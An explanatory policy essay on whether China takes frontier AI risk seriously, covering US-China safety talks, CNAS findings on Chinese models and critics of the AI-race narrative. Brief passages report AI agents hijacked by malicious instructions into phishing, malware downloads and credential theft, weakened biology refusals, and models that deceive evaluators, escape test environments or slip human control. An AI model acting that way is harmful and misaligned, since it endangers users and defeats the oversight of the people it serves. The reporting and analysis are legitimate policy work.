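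The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 upset this pattern, because China's AI companies now looked strong while the economy remained weak. Even so, the history concludes that China had moved slowly towards safety measures, and that the effort had mostly involved scientific experts. For months after the Third Plenum, there was no clear sign of a government-connected institution for AI safety.

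The cycle also suggests that any future tightening could be meant to protect valuable knowledge rather than to prevent catastrophe. After DeepSeek's success, provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet its managers, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. Those measures protected the company's knowledge but did not make its models safer. An analyst would therefore need to look at what new rules on AI companies require before counting them as evidence of concern about catastrophe.

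In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, assessed the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which gave more attention to weapons and loss of control than the first. They thought Beijing might be starting to give "real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic, but concluded that China still weighed the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks "in both rhetoric and practice".

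This was consistent with the "mounting evidence" of 2024, when Sheehan had already written that Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety. In 2025 he and Singer still expected control of political content to remain at the centre of China's binding rules. Over these years the Party added to its concerns about AI, but development and political control remained its top priorities.

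### Tests named in advance

Carnegie's researchers sometimes said in advance what would count as evidence that China took frontier AI risk seriously. This makes their work easier to check, because they could not choose the test after seeing the result.

In August 2024 Sheehan proposed watching whether China created new institutions for frontier safety or gave existing ones more power. Regulators might, for example, require developers to undergo the tests that some laboratories already ran. A body like the British and American AI safety institutes, which mainly tested advanced models, would be an even stronger sign. China created a new institution, CnAISDA, six months later, but it mainly represents the country abroad and does not itself do the testing that Sheehan considered most important.

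Singer and colleagues named the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early "litmus test" of how seriously top leaders would address frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Concordia noted that the organisers' action plan left it unclear how its proposals would be carried out. Sheehan and Singer did not return to the test in their October article.

In January 2025, Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* described how similar Chinese and Western companies' pledges had become. Until the Chinese companies keep these pledges, they are only weak evidence that the companies take the risks seriously. Concordia found that many leading developers report no safety results, which gives some reason to doubt that they are keeping them.

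The most demanding test is whether China turns its framework into binding standards. Sheehan and Singer predicted that it would do so much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. They had some grounds for this. Four months after the framework's first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in force by October 2025. But the ones in force dealt with labels for AI-generated content, which also serve the older goal of controlling information.

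A year later, the evidence on catastrophic risks was less encouraging. In a September 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao stressed that the third version of the framework is only guidance, though it mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Singer had made a similar comparison between California's new law, which requires companies to plan for AI that exceeds human control, and Chinese rules, which focus on information and data.

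None of these tests had a deadline or a minimum result, so it is hard to say when China has failed one. A reader who expects gradual progress can treat almost every partial result as confirmation.

### "AI safety in parallel"

The new AI dialogue grew out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Singer (2026) argued that week that there would never be a good time for such diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Two months later, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) set out what he thought the talks could achieve, in a proposal he called "AI safety in parallel".

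Each country would keep competing but also reduce the risks of its own systems, because its own national security required it, whatever the other did. The most important decisions would therefore be domestic. Binding agreements would be welcome, but Sheehan doubted that the two governments could reach any with real force at the moment. Singer and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2025 that countries might build safety measures separately, based on a shared technical understanding.

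The talks would be meant to help both countries make safer systems and to let each see what the other was doing. Sheehan suggested pursuing the first aim by sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Because a method of testing for an ability can also help someone build it, his rule of thumb was to share techniques that improve safety far more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he wrote, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

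That rule is hard to apply in practice because there is no accepted measure of how safe a model is. Sheehan and Singer had themselves described the science of measuring AI risks as immature. Officials would have to rely on experts' judgement about each technique. If exchanging technical details seems too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing only general approaches to testing.

Other researchers besides Singer and Sheehan have worked on this problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, might be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification would matter most if the two countries wanted an agreement that each could check, which is more than Sheehan is asking for.

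His second purpose, seeing what the other side does, addresses the fear that drives the race. If American and Chinese leaders know nothing about each other's safeguards, each will tend to assume the other is being reckless. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe Chinese assurances, but he thinks they can usually tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Such conversations wouldn't guarantee that China acts, but they would help Americans predict whether it might.

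The proposal therefore requires only that Chinese officials see some AI risks as dangers to China and are willing to discuss them seriously, not proof that China is sincere. Thorbecke also calls for mutual visibility instead of trust, but she goes further by treating China's concern as already established. Sheehan leaves open the possibility that Chinese negotiators have no real interest in safety, in which case he thinks the United States should walk away.

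He also rejects any bargain in which China promises more safety work in return for access to American chips. Safety research is difficult and never finished, so a government that does it only as a concession will probably do it badly. According to *MAD problem*, people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks between the two countries said that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment history reports only that the Chinese side sent diplomats with "other priorities" and that the talks stalled.

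### Whether it would be enough

The main objection to safety in parallel is that national self-interest may not produce enough caution. A country that delays a powerful system to make it safer bears the full burden of the delay, but other countries share the benefit if it prevents a disaster. Each government may therefore take more risk than the two would accept under a reliable agreement, and nothing in the proposal would stop a government from taking such risks to be first. Sheehan acknowledged in 2024 that the pressure to win such a race would be immense.

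Self-interest may give China's leaders more reason to address some risks than others. Singer and colleagues point out that an accident with a Chinese model would probably trouble them more than one with an American model, because China blocks most of its people from using American services. A failure at home could quickly shift the leadership's attention from innovation to risk. The incentive is weaker where most of the harm would fall abroad, for example if foreign criminals misused a Chinese model.

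Others want the two governments to attempt more. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, called for official talks to deal directly with the risk that humans lose control of the most advanced models. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, describes a more ambitious scenario called Plan A, a deal in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

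Kimmel doubts that China would accept such a deal. He thinks it might see the proposal as a hidden attempt to contain it, and he notes that China appears to be building up its nuclear forces rather than negotiating limits from a weaker position. Unenforceable promises have also failed before. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, but neither trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. These examples reasonably support starting small, but they don't show that small steps would be enough if the danger is as great as Yao believes.

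Sheehan concedes this point. He writes that, depending on how the technology develops, his approach "might well prove insufficient", and the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He doesn't say what would show that they needed to adapt, or how governments that had built nothing stronger could do so in time. A discovery that current safeguards no longer work might leave only months for negotiations that he considers out of reach today.

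The agreements of September 2026 were close to what he had proposed. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither government agreed to slow down. The channel will be useful only if both governments respond when it is used. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

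## What is the case that China is reckless or insincere about AI risk?

Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel depends on Chinese officials having some concern of their own about AI. Hawkish and sceptical analysts give four reasons for doubt. China may have no effective guardrails. Its models may threaten other countries whatever its officials believe. Its diplomats may use safety talks to gain standing or relief from American controls on chip exports. And a country that is behind in AI may skip precautions to catch up. People often make these claims together, but only the one about diplomacy is mainly about sincerity. Evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

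### Whether China has guardrails

Taken literally, Trump's remark that "China has no guardrails" is false. Ross Douthat, who was interviewing him, objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Trump himself made an exception for Xi's decisions, which implies that the government has great power over its AI companies. His larger point was that he opposed any American rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", as Financial Express reported.

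Even *Red Lines*, a hawkish account by former State Department adviser Daniel Remler for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a demanding system. Remler notes that the rules require registration and security assessments and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. He thinks the system exists to protect the Party's control, not to make AI safe in the Western sense.

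The stronger claim is that China's guardrails do not stop its models from helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This claim is about priorities and competence, and evidence could refute it, for example if a regulator blocked a model that failed a test for biological misuse, or if independent testers found that developers' safeguards held up from one model to the next. Remler's evidence, mostly from models released in 2025, suggests that the safeguards did not hold up.

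### What CNAS found in Chinese models

Remler assessed seven developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. (The paper's summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance, apparently by mistake.) He chose them by comparing their systems' intelligence, practical value and technical design. He relied on public benchmarks, developers' documents, threat reports and known uses rather than his own tests. He also consulted dozens of experts.

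He wants the United States to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese system that could run a cyberattack on its own would be dangerous even if an American system were better at it. The harms he covers are physical force, the manipulation of information, and economic dependence. Each can arise when the Party uses AI directly or when Chinese models spread abroad.

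Remler identified hacking as the most immediate danger. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, three leading Chinese models could handle common security tests but needed human guidance for complex, multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks that a mid-level operator might perform, and Remler thought Chinese systems could reach that level during 2026. DeepSeek's R1 model refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as two American models.

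Some of the CyBench scores come from Concordia AI's tests, so the hawkish case rests partly on data from an organisation that argues that China takes AI risk seriously. Other scores come from American companies that used their own testing software. Remler notes that better software raises a model's score on the same tasks, so the true gap between the two countries' models is uncertain.

He also cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and stole login details.

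R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the text questions in a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. The most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons have left out Chinese models, so Remler calls this risk uncertain. His evidence on safeguards is more damaging. When Tencent moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the share of harmful biology questions that its models refused fell from 98 to 6 per cent, and ByteDance's rate fell from 96 to 7 per cent. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had revealed the drop, and Remler infers that developers add safeguards to match published scores.

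On politics, by contrast, DeepSeek's models moved closer to the Party line. The American testing body put 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to several models and measured how far the answers repeated the Party's talking points. In Chinese, R1 scored 9.3 per cent, and the version that DeepSeek released four months later scored 25.7 per cent. American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent.

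Remler is more cautious about military use. Procurement records show the Chinese armed forces adopting more AI systems, especially from Alibaba and DeepSeek. He considers the models good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning but not yet for wider use.

He makes six recommendations to the US government:

- The Commerce Department should publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.
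- The federal cybersecurity agency should issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where companies can share information on AI threats.
- Officials should write security testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models.
- The national laboratories should run classified tests of how Chinese models perform in tasks such as weapons design.
- The State Department should hold monthly meetings with a small group of allies to share information and plan joint action.
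- The Commerce Department should report twice a year on China's AI industry.

Remler also supports tougher measures, such as tighter export controls, but thinks the government needs better information to use them well. None of the six recommendations involves talks with Beijing. He calls people who advocate cooperation on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power.

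### Dangerous models and careless people

These findings are much better evidence of a growing security threat than of what Chinese officials believe. Remler himself writes that the spread of Chinese AI gives the Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, the threat does not depend on intentions, and Chinese leaders could worry sincerely about AI while their country's models became more useful to hackers. The case for a growing threat would be weaker if tests showed that Chinese models gave attackers little help beyond what they could get elsewhere.

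Capability is also a poor measure of recklessness because American models do better on the same hacking exercises. Remler answers that American developers publish extensive documentation, submit to outside testing and work under the rule of law. That argument is about conduct, and his best evidence on Chinese conduct is the collapse in refusals, a safeguard that several companies weakened when they moved to reasoning models, although Chinese rules nominally required it. Several Chinese developers had signed international commitments to limit the use of their systems for biological weapons, yet Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks.

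This is good evidence that biological misuse was a low priority for the companies in 2025. But Remler goes too far in concluding that they "have done nothing" about the risk, because he also reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused most harmful biology questions. A lack of published safety documents can also be misleading. According to the Khaleej Times, Xiaojian Li, the head of Fangcun AI, told AFP that DeepSeek now puts much more effort into safety than it announces. His company found DeepSeek's latest lightweight model clearly safer than its predecessors, although it still behaved in some worrying ways.

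Chinese developers apparently put more sustained effort into what regulators checked most closely, which reflects the state's priorities. R1's answers moved closer to the Party's positions from one version to the next, while other companies' models came to refuse far fewer dangerous biology questions. Remler allows that some of the political bias could come from the training data rather than deliberate instruction, so the two trends are only a rough measure of effort.

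Remler's paper has less on loss of control. He leaves uncontrolled behaviour largely to other researchers because it may not be unique to Chinese systems, but one example is relevant. MiniMax claimed that its M2.7 model, released in March 2026, handled 30 to 50 per cent of the work of its own development. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had warned against AI that improves itself autonomously. This is weak evidence that China is unusually careless, because MiniMax's staff evidently still did much of the work and Remler expects Chinese developers to follow American ones in automating their research.

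### Safety talks as bargaining

Chris McGuire makes the most direct case against Beijing's sincerity in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden. He argues that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, and so will not bargain in good faith.

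McGuire's main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva. The American side sent technical experts, while the Chinese side, he writes, sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire worked on those controls in government, so he has a stake in defending them. But researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, who favour talks, give almost the same account of Geneva.

The agreed facts do not settle Beijing's motives. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the CAC and the science ministry in supporting roles. On that account, Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had treated talks on climate. If so, it was still using AI safety for diplomatic ends, but not to win chips.

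A delegation without technical experts may be a sign of bad faith, or of a government that has not decided who should handle the subject. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' promises lead to little unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. The problem affects Washington as well, where many senior officials change with each administration.

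Events in November 2026 roughly tested the claim that Beijing talks about safety to get chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it used through data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days later, Xi still asked Trump for closer communication and coordination on AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Beijing would have had little reason to keep talking if it only wanted chips.

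Chips still matter to how Chinese experts see the talks. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai discussed export controls first in its analysis of the May summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could strain relations, so Beijing may make relief from export controls a condition of further talks.

A desire for prestige is harder to rule out, because meeting the American president brings prestige whatever the two sides discuss. Chinese cooperation that brought no publicity, such as a private warning to Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, would be better evidence against that motive.

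### Whether Beijing would keep its promises

McGuire also doubts that China would honour an agreement limiting its AI. He expects Beijing to treat AI limits as a form of arms control, a subject he knows from serving as the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term. He quotes Chinese military strategists who call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and who believe that concessions in such talks helped weaken the Soviet Union. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nine months after the crisis, Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on limiting nuclear tests.

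McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor but gives no examples. Remler cites the State Department's allegations that China has carried out biological work that violates the Biological Weapons Convention and has never verified that it dismantled its old weapons programme. If true, this is a serious reason for distrust, though the charge comes from a rival government. It would count against McGuire's view if China made a concrete AI commitment that inspectors could check, and kept it at some sacrifice.

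In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human, never an AI system, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military field where either side would give up the advantages of AI. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. That agreement is broader than McGuire expected, but it may not require either side to give up much, because a human can approve an operation that AI has planned.

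McGuire still recommends talks with China, but only about safety, with export controls excluded. He would combine them with "maximum pressure" from much tighter controls on chips. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would want limits on American AI and would keep its own promises for fear that Washington would detect cheating and retaliate. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the lead would also let the United States choose its own AI rules and then press China to adopt them.

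Bessent, who negotiated with Beijing, shares part of this reasoning. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

The weak point in McGuire's plan is detecting violations. He writes that any agreement today would be impossible to verify. He expects superior American models to expose cheating later, but doesn't explain how they would find a secret training run. Until they can, a wider American lead might make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement without making it more likely to comply.

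McGuire told a panel after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support, the American broadcaster VOA reported. He still thought that talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sheehan expects much the same from talks. They differ more over what would change Chinese behaviour, with Sheehan relying on China's interest in protecting itself and McGuire on American pressure.

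### The incentive to cut corners

The last claim depends more on China being behind than on its character. A country that is behind may see time spent on safety testing as time lost. McGuire thinks the Chinese government sets its priorities out of fear of falling further behind, not fear of what criminals or terrorists could do with AI. In written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) argued that the Party knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up.

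Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, made a harsher argument to a House committee in April. He called China a "fast-following adversary" whose shortages of capital, talent and chips force it to compete by illegitimate means, and he described a campaign to steal American AI. Theft is evidence of hostility and ambition, but a company could steal a model and still test it carefully. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, may connect theft to weaker safety, since the developer can gain abilities without repeating the original company's safety work. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that distillation has led Chinese developers to cut their testing.

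At the same hearing, Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, disputed the idea of a race to a single goal, testifying that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, officials have less reason to rush towards the most dangerous systems. Companies may be different, since Remler notes that DeepSeek's chief executive is pursuing AGI and that Moonshot and Zhipu have a similar vision. The pressure to cut corners could therefore be stronger in laboratories than in ministries.

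If fear of losing the AI race makes governments careless, it can do so in the United States, which is ahead, as well as in China. According to the Khaleej Times, Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow American AI on the grounds that a slowdown could help China. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), published testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warns that myths about the competition are leading American policymakers towards "a losing path".

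The claim is also a problem for McGuire's strategy. If being behind makes China careless, a policy that widens its lag from eight months to 24 could make it more careless, at least until Beijing gave up trying to catch up and negotiated. McGuire could reply that weaker Chinese models would do less harm in the meantime. Researchers could study whether trailing makes developers careless by following the same Chinese companies as the gap changes. If the companies' testing before release became shorter or narrower as they fell behind, and recovered as they caught up, the claim would have the direct support it now lacks.

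## Why do some scholars reject the picture of a reckless China?

The argument that a country in second place will cut corners assumes that the country is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the governance of frontier AI, doubts that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to turn it into lasting world dominance. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

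Other critics of the hawkish view add that China already regulates AI heavily, that American talk of a race could start one, and that American developers are no more careful than Chinese ones. These claims are independent of one another, and none of them implies that Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an op-ed that The Wire China published after the July 2025 conference in Shanghai. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and think today's methods will probably fall short of it. They also say that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that their plans were meant to spread AI through the economy and move the country away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and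 Loke saw no sign of a Chinese version of the Manhattan Project. In the United States, a congressional commission had recommended such a programme for AGI in 2024.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state-led project on the scale Silicon Valley imagines would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The article draws on a paper that its author and Transformer's editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it extends his argument but is not an independent test of it.

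In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan accepts that Chinese companies are racing, but describes them as competing to make models cheaper to run, get them widely adopted and build them into cars, phones and robots. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since American chip controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. If necessity is the main reason, China's present course is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips.

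After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. This is partial evidence that China is not rushing to reach superintelligence, since a government in a hurry would presumably have wanted the chips. But a government that expected a long contest, and wanted to stop depending on American suppliers first, might have limited imports too.

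Jeffrey Ding offers a historical reason to doubt that the first country to reach AGI would win. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that in past industrial revolutions, spreading a general-purpose technology widely across the economy mattered more than inventing it first. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than its research output suggests, so his theory does not imply that China is winning.

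Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the race has no finish line. He expects rivals to copy any breakthrough and notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. In the spring of 2026 he put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, although Washington had tightened its chip controls in the meantime. But McGuire estimated the gap at eight months at about the same time. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly, and Graylin's evidence from the market for today's models cannot rule that out.

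Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence could arise very fast and give one state a decisive advantage over the others, but they oppose racing because the winner might lose control of it. Graylin suspects that this advantage is illusory, while they fear that winning it could lead to human extinction. Both views are reasons not to race, but Graylin's implies concentrating on using AI well, while theirs implies limiting how powerful it becomes.

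### Who promotes the race

Critics also ask who gains from the story. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims that many of the story's prominent promoters stand to benefit through investment and looser regulation, and that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. Transformer gives examples. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

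These examples are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but a claim can be self-serving and still true. The critics have interests as well. Graylin spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and he wants Washington to narrow its export controls. His experience may make him a better judge of Chinese companies, but it may also incline him to see them as ordinary competitors.

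### Signs of ambition in 2026

Some Chinese developers do want AGI. Chan names the head of DeepSeek, whom Remler also mentioned, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions to his account. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agree that American companies focus too narrowly on language models as a path to AGI. But they think commentators who praise China's practical approach overlook its continuing interest in AGI.

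That interest now appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer argues that the cautious wording suggests the state has not committed itself to any approach, and that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less dramatic than "AGI" does in English. Both points are reasonable, and a promise to explore is far from a crash programme. Still, the mention of AGI in the country's most important economic plan weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's observation that the leadership had set no goal for it.

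Transformer also stresses how varied Chinese ideas about AGI are. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that giving language models ever more computing power will be enough to reach AGI. He and Andrew Yao both think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Both are sceptical of the American method, but Zhu's institute is still trying to reach AGI by another route.

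The most awkward evidence for the critics comes from Graylin, who is one of them. After the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, he reported in an account written with Triolo, Loke and another colleague that DeepSeek was partly state-owned and that its valuation rested on expected long-term state support. The company was working on models that handle several kinds of input, such as images as well as text, because it considered this a prerequisite for AGI. Graylin answers that Chinese laboratories define AGI modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the usual Western definition as AI that can match people on most cognitive tasks, which is not much more ambitious.

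Rendall and colleagues offered further evidence in October 2026, writing that the two countries had not yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Three months earlier, however, Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. But laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to keep their models closed. He thought that officials might not have told them about the plan yet, that the government might be divided, or that the planned restriction might be narrow. Loke expected openness to continue because Xi had made it central to his speech at the conference, which she saw as a rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months decides everything.

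The evidence supports a limited version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. As far as outsiders can see, the Chinese state has not organised a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. But some people in China are pursuing AGI, and the state has a stake in the attempt. Even the limited claim would fail if Beijing began to concentrate its best chips on a single training effort. Triolo reports that officials are working with chipmakers to allocate the output of new advanced production lines, but they appear to be sharing it among several users.

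### From "not racing" to "worried"

A government that thinks AGI is far off has little reason to hurry towards it, but also little reason to fear losing control of it soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence that Chinese advisers are unconvinced about AGI is therefore also some evidence that they are not alarmed about losing control. An official who dismisses superintelligence could still worry about misuse such as cyberattacks, because criminals can do serious damage with models that fall well short of AGI.

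In The Wire China, the two writers argue that China is not racing and that it is taking "meaningful steps on governance and safety". They cite work on a national AI law, the 2024 Party resolution and the launch of CnAISDA. But China had delayed the law, and the Carnegie researchers interpret the other two more cautiously. Matt Sheehan agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about the race. He told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The two sides disagree about how much concern for safety can be read into the official documents.

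Graylin makes a stronger claim about regulation, calling China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and saying that its models go through government review before public release. This is a good answer to American companies that say they cannot accept rules because China has none, but it does not show that China fears catastrophe. People close to the regulators later told Graylin in Shanghai that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid little attention to misuse for biological or chemical weapons. The laboratories generally treated safety as compliance, found the existing rules burdensome and gave loss of control almost no priority.

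Graylin's account is more credible because he has argued against hawkish policies for years and so had little incentive to give it. He concluded that Chinese regulators were unlikely to be receptive to proposals for cooperation on loss of control, but might be more open to proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists.

Triolo attended the same conference and came away much more hopeful. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". A growing network of Chinese bodies that test models and study extreme risks also impressed him. But he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, the most technically capable of these bodies, could legally demand access to a competitor's model before its release.

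Graylin's and Triolo's accounts may be compatible. Graylin's account of safety relies on developers and people close to the regulators, whereas Triolo wrote mainly about Xi's speech and the institutions that do research and testing. If both are right, the people in China who worry most about frontier risk still have little power over the companies that build the models.

The critics can reasonably reply that their argument does not depend on China being worried about AI risk. Those who want the United States to race say it must because China is racing. If China is not racing, Washington can take more care, whatever Chinese officials think about rogue AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say they do not consider China's approach perfect, and claim only that there is more room for cooperation than Americans believe.

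They could add that a country that uses existing models in factories and hospitals takes less risk of losing control than one that builds ever more powerful systems. But if Chinese models trail American ones by two or three months, as Graylin himself estimates, Chinese developers will reach dangerous capabilities soon after their American rivals, even if their government never wanted a race. The reply also does not address Remler's worry about what Chinese models let their users do, which would remain even if Beijing had no interest in superintelligence.

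### Does talk of a race create one?

Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Safe AGI is slower and harder to build than unsafe AGI, so a race would leave less time for safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. The least cautious competitor could then determine the outcome for everyone.

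Triolo was already more pessimistic in 2025. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he called the arms race an apparent "self-fulfilling prophecy", which is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that it is largely a fiction. He was especially worried about misjudgement. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. Either government might also attack the other's data centres. Triolo blames American policy for blocking an international AI safety system, since no guardrails could be accepted worldwide without China.

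There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour. The best example comes from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, who was in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. The account is plausible, but it is one person's experience. Several Chinese developers also told Graylin that laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners, though their testimony deserves some discount because they want the chips.

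Two facts weaken this argument. American fears of losing to China began in 2017, after China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so Beijing's general ambition did not begin as a response to American talk of a race. Concordia's counts also show that Chinese research on frontier safety grew quickly while Washington was tightening its chip controls. American pressure has evidently not stopped Chinese scientists from working on safety, though it may have made officials less willing to listen to them, which the counts don't measure.

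Graylin uses game theory to argue that Washington has misunderstood its position. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by competing whatever the other does, so both compete and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Graylin objects that this describes a single round between players who cannot communicate, whereas governments meet repeatedly and can observe each other. For the commercial side of AI he prefers the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. It is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Graylin says the United States is hunting the stag alone by pursuing superintelligence, while China collects hares in the form of practical applications.

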